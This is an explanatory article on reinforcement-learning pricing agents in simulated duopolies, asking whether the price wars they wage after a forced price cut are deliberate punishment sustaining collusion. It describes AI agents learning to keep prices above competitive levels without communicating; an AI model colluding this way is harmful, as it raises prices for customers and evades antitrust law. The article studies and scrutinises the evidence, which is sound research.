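# Price wars learned by pricing algorithms, and whether they are deliberate punishment

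## How a pricing agent learns, and what would make its price war a punishment

Many firms let software set their prices. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, but newer ones can use reinforcement learning. A program that learns this way tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each (here, profit), and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Economists have built simulated markets to study what happens when two such programs compete for the same customers.

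Many pairs of pricing agents settle on prices well above the competitive level, even though they cannot communicate and have no instruction to cooperate. When a researcher forces one agent to cut its price, the other cuts too, and after a short price war both raise their prices again. If human firms did this, an economist would be inclined to read the price war as punishment, meant to discourage price-cutting. Whether that reading fits the agents is disputed, and the dispute bears on the law. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) argues that collusion by self-taught programs does not violate the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements between competitors, and he proposes a way to make it unlawful.

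### The market

Much of this research uses one small market, the baseline of Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each round both choose a price at the same time, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit and sees what the other charged. Then another round begins, with no final round in sight. A unit costs 1 to make. The quantity that firm 1 sells follows a logit formula, in which a firm's share of customers falls smoothly as its price rises relative to its rival's:

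q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 2 is each product's quality, the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch between the two products (a smaller number means they switch more readily), and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

When both firms charge the Nash price, about 1.473, neither gains by changing its own price in a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximizes the two firms' joint profit. A price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the profits in the first three rows below, and the fourth row follows from the demand formula.

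| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.3679 | 0.1180 |
| 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

Each firm earns 51 percent more profit when both charge the joint monopoly price of 1.925 than when both charge the Nash price. But if its rival charges 1.925, a firm can earn even more in a single round by undercutting to about 1.66. In a market that lasted only one round, this incentive to undercut would push both firms down to the Nash price.

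A price cut that raises profit in one round can lower it over several. The standard market has a discount factor of 0.95, so a firm values profit one round later at 95 percent of profit now. Suppose firm 1 undercuts to 1.66, firm 2 answers with one round at the Nash price, and then both go back to 1.925. Over the two affected rounds firm 1 earns 0.4117 + 0.95 × 0.2229, or about 0.623. It would have earned 0.3375 + 0.95 × 0.3375, or about 0.658, by keeping its price unchanged. A single round of retaliation is therefore enough to make the cut unprofitable. Deterring a less patient firm takes a stronger threat, and below some discount factor no threat of this kind works. Calvano and colleagues calculate that if firm 2 answered any deviation with low prices for ever (a strategy called grim trigger), monopoly pricing could survive only at discount factors above about 0.4.

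Researchers summarise the outcome of a simulation on one of two scales. The profit gain measures average profit on a scale from 0 at the Nash profit to 1 at the monopoly profit. The collusion index does the same for average price, from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use similar names and often the same symbol for both. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines its collusion index on prices, while *Market Signal Injection* (2026) defines a "collusiveness index" on profits. If two firms both charge the price halfway between Nash and monopoly, their collusion index is 0.5 but their profit gain is about 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price.

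### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

The agents in the early experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs. Calvano and colleagues let each agent choose among 15 prices, evenly spaced from about 1.43 to 1.97. Before choosing, the agent observes a state, which is both agents' prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The table holds one estimate for each price in each state, or 3,375 in all.

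Each of these numbers is a Q-value, an estimate of the profit from charging that price in that state plus the discounted profit in all later rounds if the agent chooses well from then on. This discounted later profit is called the continuation value. The state contains only last round's prices, with no record of earlier prices or of whether a firm chose its price or an experimenter imposed it.

After each round the agent revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

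new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, p′) ]

Here s is the state, p the price, π the profit just earned, δ the discount factor and s′ the new state. The maximum is the highest entry for s′ in the agent's own table. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and Calvano and colleagues' main experiment uses 0.15. All other entries stay the same.

Undercutting can become less attractive to an agent even when it raises that round's profit. Suppose both firms charged 1.925 last round. Agent 1 now tries 1.473 while its rival stays at 1.925, so agent 1 earns 0.3679 instead of the 0.3375 it would have earned by holding its price. Suppose also that its old entry for this move was 6.00, and that its best entry for the new state, in which it was cheap and its rival expensive, is 5.20. (Both entries are invented for illustration. For comparison, earning 0.3375 per round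 forever is worth 6.75, and earning 0.2229 per round is worth about 4.46.) The bracket comes to 0.3679 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.308, and the new entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.308 = 5.896, so undercutting has become less attractive. If the best entry for the new state had been 6.00, the new entry would have been about 6.01, making undercutting slightly more attractive.

The result depends on that 5.20. An entry like this becomes low when earlier visits to the state led to poor profits, for instance because the rival tended to set low prices there. Retaliation enters the calculation only in this way. The agent does not separately model its rival or forecast its prices; the rival's behaviour affects the table through profits and the states that follow. This information spreads slowly because each visit passes it back only one step.

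If an agent always chose the price with the highest entry, it might never discover a better one, so part of the time it picks a price at random. This exploration fades during training: the probability of a random price in round t is e^(−βt), where β is a small number. In the main experiment β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so an agent still chooses at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million. Over the whole of training, the agent visits each entry about 20 times through random choice alone.

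### Learning against a learner

According to Calvano and colleagues, Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, Q-learning by a single agent converges to the best possible policy. The agent must keep trying every action in every state it keeps returning to, while its exploration rate gradually falls to zero. The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same profits and next states with the same probabilities.

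A rival that is also learning makes the environment non-stationary. Agent 2 is part of agent 1's environment, and its responses change as it updates its own table and explores less. Den Boer and colleagues describe the strategy that an agent is trying to learn as a "moving target". Early in training the rival prices almost at random, so the best reply is the same whatever happened last round (about 1.58 on the 15-price grid), and an agent gains nothing by reacting to the rival's last price. Later the rival does react, and how it reacts may change again. If a state stops arising, its entry in agent 1's table can therefore keep an estimate made against a rule that agent 2 no longer follows.

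Two Q-learners are not guaranteed to settle on fixed strategies, or to be playing well against each other if they do, so Calvano and colleagues check both. They stop training once neither agent's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds. They then compute each agent's best response, the most profitable strategy against the other's final one, and compare it with what the agent learned.

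### What economists mean by punishment

The theory of repeated games had an account of punishment long before anyone applied it to algorithms. In Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), as summarised in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), firms cooperate until one defects, then revert permanently to Nash pricing. Abreu (1988) generalised the idea. In his definition, a strategy profile specifies an initial path of play, a punishment for leaving that path, and a further punishment for leaving a punishment.

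The last clause is there because a firm that cuts its price to punish a rival may also hurt itself, so once the rival has cheated, the firm might prefer not to punish it. In the stick-and-carrot strategies that Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) introduced to this setting, firms return to cooperation after a harsh phase. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, firms carry out the harsh phase because failing to punish would prolong it and delay the reward at the end.

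Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take two features from this tradition as essential. The strategy must prescribe a path and respond to departures in a way that makes them unprofitable, and carrying out the threatened response must itself be worthwhile given the scheme. Calvano and colleagues rely on a similar definition from Harrington, in which firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces, so the penalty has to be credible and severe enough to deter departures.

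High prices by themselves do not meet the definition. In Harrington's example, a group of firms lobbies the government for a price floor. Prices end up above the competitive level, but no firm is holding another to them. Den Boer and colleagues make the same point about algorithms. Two programs that always charged the monopoly price, whatever the other did, would have a profit gain of 1. But either firm could switch to a program that undercut its rival, and the rival's program would never respond.

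The distinction matters in practice. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimise, so regulators should worry less about high prices caused by such failures than about high prices set by programs that play well. Tran and Yu (2026) add in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that breaking up an enforced cartel is a different task from correcting agents that misread their market, so the remedies differ.

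Harrington's account is ambiguous in a way that matters for learning agents. His definition concerns strategies, which a researcher can read from a Q-learner's table. But when he explains why the scheme works, he says that each firm recognises that its price today will cause its rivals' prices tomorrow, and that the firms share an understanding that they are all using such a strategy. Human managers usually have both the strategy and the understanding, but while a Q-learner has a strategy, it is much less clear what in its table would count as understanding. Tran and Yu leave understanding out of their definition and call a response enforcement if it is more aggressive than a non-punishing rival's and makes the deviation unprofitable, "whatever rule produces it". That is sensible for someone auditing a market, but it leaves open why the agent responds as it does.

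### Forcing a deviation

Trained agents rarely undercut each other, so watching them play reveals little about what would happen if one did. Researchers usually run a forced-deviation test instead. They train a pair of agents until its behaviour is stable and, in most versions, freeze the policies by switching off learning and exploration. They then override one agent's price for a single round, typically with the price that would earn it the most in that round. Both agents choose their own prices again from the next round on. The researchers record whether the other agent lowers its price, whether and how quickly prices return to their old level, and whether the forced agent ends up with more or less discounted profit than it would have had without the cut.

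Tran and Yu run the test by copying a running market, forcing the deviation in one copy and leaving the other undisturbed. Both copies get the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the deviation. This pairing matters most for agents whose choices are partly random, such as language models. The comparison is simpler for frozen Q-learners because they play deterministically, so the undisturbed path is known exactly.

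The test forces one agent to cut its price, which puts the pair in a state that its own play would not have reached. Behaviour in such a state is called off path, and behaviour when the agents play undisturbed is called on path. In the first experiments, the other agent also cut its price, prices later came back up, and the forced cut usually lost money.

### Three ways for a retaliating cut to score well

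We call the forced agent A and the agent that responds B. When B lowers its price, its table must rank a low price above a high one in that state. Each entry in the table is the sum of current profit and continuation value, so we can't tell from the ranking which part produced it, or how.

B may cut its price simply because doing so immediately raises its profit. If A has dropped to 1.66 and stays there, B earns about 0.20 by holding at 1.925 and about 0.30 by coming down to 1.55. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm that maximizes only current profit cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cuts, depending on the prices involved, and they count only cuts beyond this baseline as possible punishment. A fall in B's price is therefore weak evidence of anything strategic. A fall below B's most profitable price for the round is more suggestive, because B gives up profit.

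The cut may also change A's next prices, even if A's rule never changes. A's next price depends partly on B's price this round, so B can lead A to charge more later. Suppose the market has only the Nash and monopoly prices, and A charges the high price after rounds in which the two firms' prices were equal and the low price after rounds in which they differed (the strategy called win-stay, lose-shift). A has just undercut, so it will charge the low price again. If B matches it, B earns 0.2229, the prices are equal, and both can charge the high price from the next round. If B keeps the high price for a round, it earns 0.1180, the prices still differ, and it faces the same choice again. The Q-values are about 6.64 for matching and 6.42 for keeping the high price. About half of the 0.21 difference is current profit (0.105), and the other half comes from returning to high prices earlier (0.109).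 Both raise the Q-value of B's cut, and someone who saw only the cut could not tell how much each contributed.

Finally, the cut may change the rule that A learns. While A is still in training, each costly reply to an undercut lowers A's entry for undercutting, as in the worked update above, and after enough of them A may stop undercutting. This is closest to what people mean when they say a firm started a price war to teach a competitor a lesson. The Q-learning formula has no term for this effect, because B's update uses B's profit and B's table but not A's table. The effect may also come too slowly to matter much to B. A's entries shift over many visits to the same state, and at a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1 percent as much as profit now. Some other algorithms do take the opponent into account. Tran and Yu cite work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma,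 a game with the same conflict between joint and private interest, in which ordinary learners defect and "opponent-aware" ones copy the other player's last move.

When the policies are frozen, B's price cut can still affect what A charges next, but A can no longer learn from it. If B retaliates then, it acts on entries it learned while A's rule was still changing.

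## The first experiments: a forced price cut, a short price war and a return to high prices

The best-known evidence that pricing agents punish undercutting is a graph in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 article. It shows the average prices of 1,000 pairs of trained agents after the researchers make one agent in each pair undercut the other. The other agent's price drops, and within several rounds both prices are back near their old level. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who later re-examined the result, economists took this as evidence of a reward-punishment scheme, which Harrington's definition of collusion requires. That reading made the article a landmark for competition policy. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but researchers had measured outcomes and paid little attention to the strategies behind them.

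### How the pairs trained

The agents are the Q-learners described above. Calvano and colleagues call one pair's training a session. At the start of a session, each entry in an agent's table is the discounted profit the agent would earn if its rival always priced at random. This is a reasonable first guess because the rival does begin by pricing at random. Exploration gives each pair a different history, so the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

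They also varied how the agents learn, combining 100 learning rates (from 0.025 to 0.25) with 100 speeds at which exploration fades. An agent reaches each entry by random choice only about four times at the fastest speed, which the researchers judge barely enough for decent learning, and about 450 times at the slowest. Nearly all sessions settled down, after about 400,000 rounds where exploration was brief and several million where it was long. The average in the middle of the range was 850,000. In practice a pair settles down only when exploration has almost ended.

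The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole range of settings. The researchers chose the combination of learning rate and exploration speed described above for closer study. The average gain there was 85 percent.

Even with these settings fixed, the pairs settled into different pricing patterns. In 28 percent of sessions both agents charged the same constant price, and in 37 percent each charged a constant price but the two prices differed. In another 24 percent the pair alternated between two sets of prices, and in the remaining 12 percent the pair went through longer cycles and earned somewhat less. Among the pairs that settled on the same constant price, the most frequent price was 1.78, about two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Most agents were playing a best response to their partner, or close to it.

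### The forced cut

Calvano and colleagues asked whether the agents kept their prices high because they were missing a chance to earn more, or because a price cut would be unprofitable once the rival responded. To find out, they ran the forced-deviation test on the trained pairs, trying every lower price on the grid, including the one that earned the most in the round of the cut.

The table below covers pairs that had settled on 1.78. The next-round prices are averages across sessions, calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report. The fourth column shows the rival's most profitable price for one round if the forced agent kept its new price, calculated from the demand formula.

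| Forced price | Rival's next price | Forced agent's next price | Rival's best one-round reply to the forced price | Share of cuts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 99% |
| 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 98% |

The rival cut its price by about 13 percent whether the forced cut was large or tiny. A firm that simply adjusted to the forced price would have set its own price anywhere between 1.46 and 1.59. Rivals in pairs that started from higher prices cut more (up to about 20 percent from the top of the grid), and those in pairs that started lower cut less, so the rival's next price was usually between 1.5 and 1.6.

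The forced agent doesn't go straight back to 1.78 either. After a deep cut it raises its price a little, and after a shallow one it lowers its price further, so in both cases it ends up just above its rival. The researchers write that it is "tempting to say" that this agent takes part in its own punishment, and argue that it must at least be anticipating the punishment. Otherwise it would have had no reason to keep its price low once it could set its own price again, because its rival's last price was still high.

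From there both prices climb gradually, and the episode usually ends after five to seven rounds. By then the forced agent has lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. At a discount factor of 0.95, the whole future is worth 20 rounds of current profit, so the loss equals 60 to 80 percent of one round's profit. When the researchers forced the cut with the highest immediate profit, it lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. Cuts lasting five rounds instead of one led to a similar pattern.

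This price war differs from the schemes in economic textbooks. Calvano and colleagues never saw grim trigger, and they explain that agents that explore would not learn it because one agent would eventually try a low price at random. Both would then charge low prices until further random trials happened to raise them again. A strategy can survive exploration only if it leads back to high prices. The pattern is closer to Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategies, but it is milder, since prices stay well above the Nash price, and prices recover gradually rather than abruptly.

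The researchers give two further reasons for calling the price war punishment. First, when the forced cut is small, to 1.74, just below the old level, both agents drop to about 1.55 in the next round. If the agents were only a stable system returning to its resting point after a disturbance, prices should start rising from 1.74 at once, so the researchers find the extra fall hard to explain that way. "But it makes perfect sense as part of a punishment," they write. Second, across settings, profits in undisturbed play tended to be higher where the rival's first cut was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76.

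The extra fall is evidence against a simple drift back to rest, but it doesn't show that the rival gives up profit to punish. Both agents lower their prices in the same round. Against an opponent at 1.55, the most profitable price for that round is about 1.51, slightly below the rival's 1.54. The rival earns about 0.25 at 1.54 and would have earned about 0.20 by staying at 1.78. On these averages, each agent's low price is a good immediate reply to the other's. This doesn't explain how two agents with separate tables came to lower their prices in the same round. A learned punishment would explain it, but so might other kinds of learned coordination. Averages can also hide sessions in which one agent went lower than its current profit justified.

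### Play in the other states

A forced price cut takes a pair of agents through only a few of the 225 states. Since the trained strategies are tables, Calvano and colleagues could also start a pair from every state and follow where it went. In one session they describe in detail, every state led back to the pair's usual prices, in 6 steps on average and 18 at most. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned from any starting point. They regard this as evidence that the agents can restart cooperation after almost any disturbance.

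In the session the researchers describe, prices returned by much the same route wherever they started. They first moved toward the low end, with both firms charging similar amounts, and then climbed. The researchers infer that the agents punish joint departures in much the same way as one-sided ones. That fits a punishment scheme, but it also means that the low prices are not a response specifically to undercutting.

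Subgame perfection requires each agent's strategy to be a best response from every state, including states that never arise in normal play. The agents very rarely meet this standard. The researchers don't find this surprising, since there are so many states and the agents learn only by trial and error. They calculate that an agent forgoes less than 2 percent of its payoff on average across all states. Still, in the theory of repeated games a threat must be worth carrying out, which depends on what the agents do in the states that never arise in normal play. The agents come close to meeting this condition but don't quite meet it.

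Their off-path behaviour also varies widely from pair to pair. How hard an agent punishes depends "rather capriciously" on how far prices are from their usual level. When the researchers averaged the strategies of pairs that had settled on the same prices, the only recognisable pattern was that agents charged high prices when prices were at their usual level and lower ones otherwise. The smooth price war in the famous graph is an average over many different rules. The researchers checked whether averaging had created the pattern, and found that prices fell and recovered similarly across sessions, with the most variation in the first few rounds.

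### Agents without memory, and agents that discount the future

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, removing the threat should lower them. Calvano and colleagues had reason to check this because of a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, which simulated Q-learning firms that choose quantities. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than firms with both. Punishment could not explain this, so it looked like a failure to learn.

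Calvano and colleagues first took away the agents' memory. An agent without memory does not observe last round's prices, so its rival's undercutting in one round cannot change what it charges in the next. Profit gains were then modest, only slightly above what the coarse price grid produces by itself. (The grid does not contain the exact Nash price. If both firms charge the nearest available price below it, the profit gain is about −2 percent, and if they charge the nearest one above it, about 12 percent.)

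This result supports the claim that high prices in this market depend on the agents' ability to react to each other. Punishment requires that ability, but so does any other rule that bases this round's price on what happened in the last round, including win-stay, lose-shift. Removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, which changes how the agents learn as well as what they can do.

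The second test kept the algorithms' memory and lowered the discount factor. The profit gain fell smoothly, from over 80 percent at 0.95 to 16 percent at 0.35, which is hardly more than the price grid alone can produce. The decline began well above 0.4, the level below which even grim trigger could not sustain monopoly pricing.

This is a more direct test of whether the agents are sensitive to later consequences. At a discount factor of zero, a table entry contains only the current round's profit, so even a costly price war can't make undercutting look worse. If agents hold back from undercutting because their tables record poor profits afterwards, their restraint should weaken as the discount factor falls, and it did over most of the range.

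But when the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain turned up again. The rise was small, but theory predicts the opposite. Calvano and colleagues think it happens because the discount factor also affects how fast an agent learns. Suppose an agent earns the same profit π every round, so that its entry has settled at π / (1 − δ). An update adds απ of fresh profit to this entry, and as a share of the whole entry that is:

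απ ÷ [π / (1 − δ)] = α(1 − δ)

With a learning rate of 0.15, this share is 0.75 percent at a discount factor of 0.95, almost 10 percent at 0.35 and 15 percent at zero. An impatient agent therefore overwrites its old estimates much faster. While the rival is still pricing at random, each round's profit is a noisy signal, and an agent that gives the latest rounds more weight may fail to learn which price is best. The researchers believe this but report no separate test of it.

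If they are right, the explanation applies to the rest of the curve too. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 makes later profit count for less, but it also changes how the agents learn, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The large fall is still good evidence that later profit matters to these agents. It is better evidence of why an agent refrains from undercutting than of why its rival retaliates. An agent could learn that price cuts lead to bad rounds even if its rival didn't retaliate to deter it.

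### The time it takes to learn

Calvano and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and the caveat they stress most is that the algorithms learn slowly. If a round lasted five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take about eight years, and no firm would wait that long for its software to learn. Q-learning is slow because it revises one entry per round. The researchers chose it because it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, whereas faster methods based on neural networks require many design choices that are hard to justify on economic grounds.

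They give reasons to think that the delay matters less than it seems. Profits rise above the competitive level long before the agents settle. In financial markets, where a round can last a fraction of a second, millions of rounds might take only days, although their model would need changes to fit those markets. Firms could also train their software in simulation before using it. But an agent trained with one partner coordinates poorly with a new one at first, so the benefit of training in simulation is uncertain.

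Another caveat is that costs and demand in the simulated market are the same for both firms and never change, so a price cut can only be a departure from the usual prices or a random trial. In a real market, a firm may cut its price because its costs have fallen. A rival that can't see those costs has to guess whether it is being cheated, and the researchers think this could make collusion harder to sustain. They also leave open whether agents built on different algorithms would coordinate as easily as two copies of the same one.

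### More firms, and firms that take turns

The pattern persisted under many changes to the original market. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, and the price wars after a forced cut were generally longer and harsher. The pattern weakened most when one firm could enter and leave at random. The profit gain fell below 60 percent, and retaliation was mild enough that a sizable fraction of forced cuts were profitable. This suggests that prices can stay high even when punishment is not fully effective.

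Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had the firms set prices in turn rather than simultaneously because, he argues, real sellers are unlikely to update their prices at the same moment. His market follows a 1988 model by Maskin and Tirole. Both firms sell the same product and have no costs. The one with the lower price serves all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them. Each price stands for two rounds, and an agent sees only its rival's current price. In the main version, the agents choose from seven prices from 0 to 1, so each agent's table has just 49 entries.

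Klein ran 1,000 pairs for 500,000 rounds each. In 667 of them, the agents reached what he calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits are above the competitive level and neither agent could do better against the other's strategy. Of these, 241 settled on the monopoly price of 0.5, and he ran the forced-deviation test on those. The cut set off a downward spiral of prices, the agent that made it lost money overall, and after a few rounds the price returned to 0.5. In each run the price jumps back in one step. The average recovery looks gradual, like the one in Calvano and colleagues' graph, only because Klein's pairs jump at different times.

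The 241 pairs are the most successful quarter of the sample, so the test gives little evidence about the others. Turn-taking also makes the price war easier to explain without punishment. Suppose one firm has just cut its price from 1/2 to 1/3. If the other stays at 1/2, it sells nothing that round. If it matches the cut, it earns 0.111, and if it goes down to 1/6, it earns 0.139. The cut to 1/6, the first step of the price war, is therefore the most profitable reply for the current round, and an agent that ignored the future would make it too. The return to 1/2 is harder to explain this way, because the firm that raises its price first sells nothing until its rival follows, so it has to count on later profit.

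Klein also found that the result depends on the number of prices the firms can choose from. With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no pairs reached an equilibrium. Prices moved in Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a higher price and the undercutting began again. The same firm always made the costly jump. Average profits stayed above the competitive level, but prices fell as part of normal play, without a deviation to set them off.

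### Hidden output and changing costs

In the markets described so far, an agent can see exactly what its rival charged. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), a second study by the four economists who wrote the 2020 article, removes this information. Firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. Demand is randomly high or low each round. An agent observes only the last market price, so when the price is low it often can't tell whether its rival produced more or demand was weak. Green and Porter showed theoretically in 1984 that firms in such markets can still collude if they respond to low prices, whatever their cause, with a temporary price war.

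Agents that could not see each other's output reached a profit gain of 76 percent, compared with 80 percent for agents that could, with equally random demand. Calzolari and colleagues then forced one agent to expand its output for one round. The other agent expanded too, and both gradually returned to their old levels. The response was harsher when demand was low. An agent can mistake its rival's expansion for a fall in demand when demand is high, but not when it is already low.

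An agent that remembers only one round cannot count how long a price war has lasted, so the average strategy uses the price instead. Calzolari and colleagues describe the intensity of the punishment as a substitute for a clock. After a low price, an agent produces more than usual, but not enough to keep the price as low as it was. The next price is therefore a little higher, the agent then raises output by a little less, and the price war fades out.

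This is in one respect stronger evidence than the price-setting experiments. When firms set prices, a rival's cut usually makes a lower price more profitable right away, so retaliation can be hard to tell from ordinary adjustment. When firms set quantities, a firm that expects its rival to produce more should produce less to maximise its profit in that round, so an agent that expands after its rival has expanded is not just adjusting to the rival's new output. But colluding firms produce less than would be most profitable in a single round, so an agent that stops restricting its output also raises its current profit, whether or not its expansion deters its rival.

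A chance fall in demand sets off the same price wars. It lowers the price, and the agents respond as they would to a rival's expansion. In Green and Porter's theory, firms must respond this way, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand. The agents, however, cannot respond in any other way, because their state is the last price, and a given price leads to the same output whatever caused it.

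In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, the agents can see changes in demand. At high discount factors they charge the same high price whether demand is strong or weak, which Ye attributes to collusive strategies.

Ballestero's thesis, *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, also studies firms that price in turn, but makes their costs random. When the uncertainty is not too large, the agents can still coordinate on a steady price or on an Edgeworth cycle. As it grows, collusive outcomes become harder to reach and only price wars remain, although profits stay above the competitive level. These price wars are difficult to interpret as a way of defending a steady high price, because they persist after steady prices have disappeared.

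## Markets with two prices, where every learned strategy can be listed

With 15 prices, nobody can check every pair of strategies that two agents might learn, because the number of possible pairs has 530 digits. Den Boer and colleagues therefore gave each firm only two prices, the Nash price of 1.473 (low) and the monopoly price of 1.925 (high). They kept the demand, the costs and the discount factor of 0.95, so the profits are the same as before: 0.3375 each when both prices are high, 0.2229 each when both are low, 0.3679 for a firm that undercuts and 0.1180 for the firm it undercuts.

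Two prices give four states. A strategy picks a price for each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies and 256 pairs. That is few enough for a computer to find every equilibrium, meaning every pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other from all four states.

### Three equilibria

There are never more than three equilibria, and in each of them both firms use the same strategy.

| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Always-low | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
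|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | low | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | low | low |
| low, low | low | low | high |

Den Boer and colleagues accept that grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can be read as reward-punishment schemes, since both answer a high price with a high price and an undercut with a low one. The two strategies differ only in what they do after both players charge the low price. Two grim-trigger players never recover from a single low price, even an accidental one, while two win-stay, lose-shift players charge the low price together for one round and then return to the high price.

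Always-low is an equilibrium however much the agents explore, but the other two are equilibria only if the agents don't explore too much. Suppose each agent prices at random 51.5 percent of the time. Half of the random prices are low, so a grim-trigger rival charges the low price in about one round in four even when its table prescribes the high one. Under den Boer and colleagues' payoffs, charging high instead of low then costs a firm about 0.050 in current profit on average. In return, the firm preserves a run of high prices that lasts about four rounds on average and is also worth about 0.050. If the agents explore any more than this, the low price is better.

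Win-stay, lose-shift requires an exploration rate below 29.2 percent. Its penalty lasts only one round, and an undercut goes unpunished if the rival randomly charges the low price in the same round, because the two prices then match.

In the simulations, the exploration rate fell as e^(−0.0001t), dropping below 51.5 percent in round 6,633 and below 29.2 percent in round 12,308. At first, more and more of the 1,000 simulated pairs settled into always-low. Grim-trigger pairs began to appear slowly after round 6,633. The number of win-stay, lose-shift pairs was negligible until round 12,308, then grew until about round 40,000.

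### Where the simulations ended

After learning, 41 percent of the pairs played win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent played grim trigger, and 3.6 percent played always-low. The other 53 percent or so were not in equilibrium, meaning that at least one agent could have earned more with a different strategy. Both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time. The two retaliating equilibria (win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger) cover only 43 percent of pairs, so at least 30 of those 75 percentage points come from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

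Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the agents do not "systematically" learn to collude. They use the word to mean with probability one, which is a demanding standard. Of the pairs that reached any equilibrium, almost nine in ten reached win-stay, lose-shift, so that strategy is a common result of this kind of training. But it is far from the only way the agents reach high prices.

The share also depends on how the agents explore. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift together account for about 55 percent of pairs when exploration fades 100 times more slowly, and for 1 percent when it fades 100 times faster. The share of win-stay, lose-shift alone falls to about 36 percent when the agents start at an exploration rate of 29.2 percent, so that the strategy is possible from the first round.

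Den Boer and colleagues also explain how a pair gets from always-low to win-stay, lose-shift. Both agents have to come to prefer the high price after a round in which both charged it. But agents that normally charge the low price see such a round only if both pick the high price at random. The chance of that is about 2 percent in round 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent by round 40,000. After such a round, an agent's preference for the high price grows if the two agents again choose the same price and shrinks if they choose different ones, since undercutting earns 0.3679 and being undercut earns 0.1180. The two agents also have to switch at about the same time, because if one switches alone, its rival keeps undercutting it and it may switch back.

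In this account, the agents depend on lucky coincidences. Poor profits after mismatched prices lower the estimated value of undercutting, but there is no step in which one agent retaliates and the other learns from it.

### High profits that arrive too late

Den Boer and colleagues also question whether a firm would benefit from any of this. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 rounds makes up less than 0.1 percent of a firm's total discounted profit. In the original 15-price market, the agents take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and they price at random in more than 164 of the first 165. The firm's discounted profit therefore comes almost entirely from random pricing.

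On the original grid, random pricing alone earns a good profit, with a profit gain of about 0.50, because most of the 15 prices lie above the Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, it earns 22 percent less than the Nash profit. Raising the discount factor towards 1 makes firms give more weight to later rounds, but it also makes the retaliating equilibria disappear from the two-price simulations.

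A rival could also use different software. Den Boer and colleagues tried a standard algorithm called Exp3, which has no memory of the last round's prices and shifts gradually towards prices that have earned more. They scored the algorithms on a scale like the profit gain, but counting discounted profit from the first round onward. With 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.9999, Exp3 scored 0.62 against a Q-learner's 0.26. Two Q-learners scored 0.49 each, so either firm would gain by switching to Exp3 if the other did not.

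These are good reasons to doubt that firms would choose Q-learning in order to collude, but they do little to explain why a trained agent retaliates.

### A price war from a pair that is not in equilibrium

The forced-deviation test cannot tell the equilibrium pairs from all the others. Den Boer and colleagues show this with a pair of strategies that are neither grim trigger nor win-stay, lose-shift. Firm A charges the low price only after a round in which it undercut B. Firm B charges the low price only after a round in which A undercut it. After anything else, both charge the high price. Now force A to cut its price once:

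| Round | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | high | high |
| Forced cut | low | high |
| Next round | low | low |
| Round after that | high | high |

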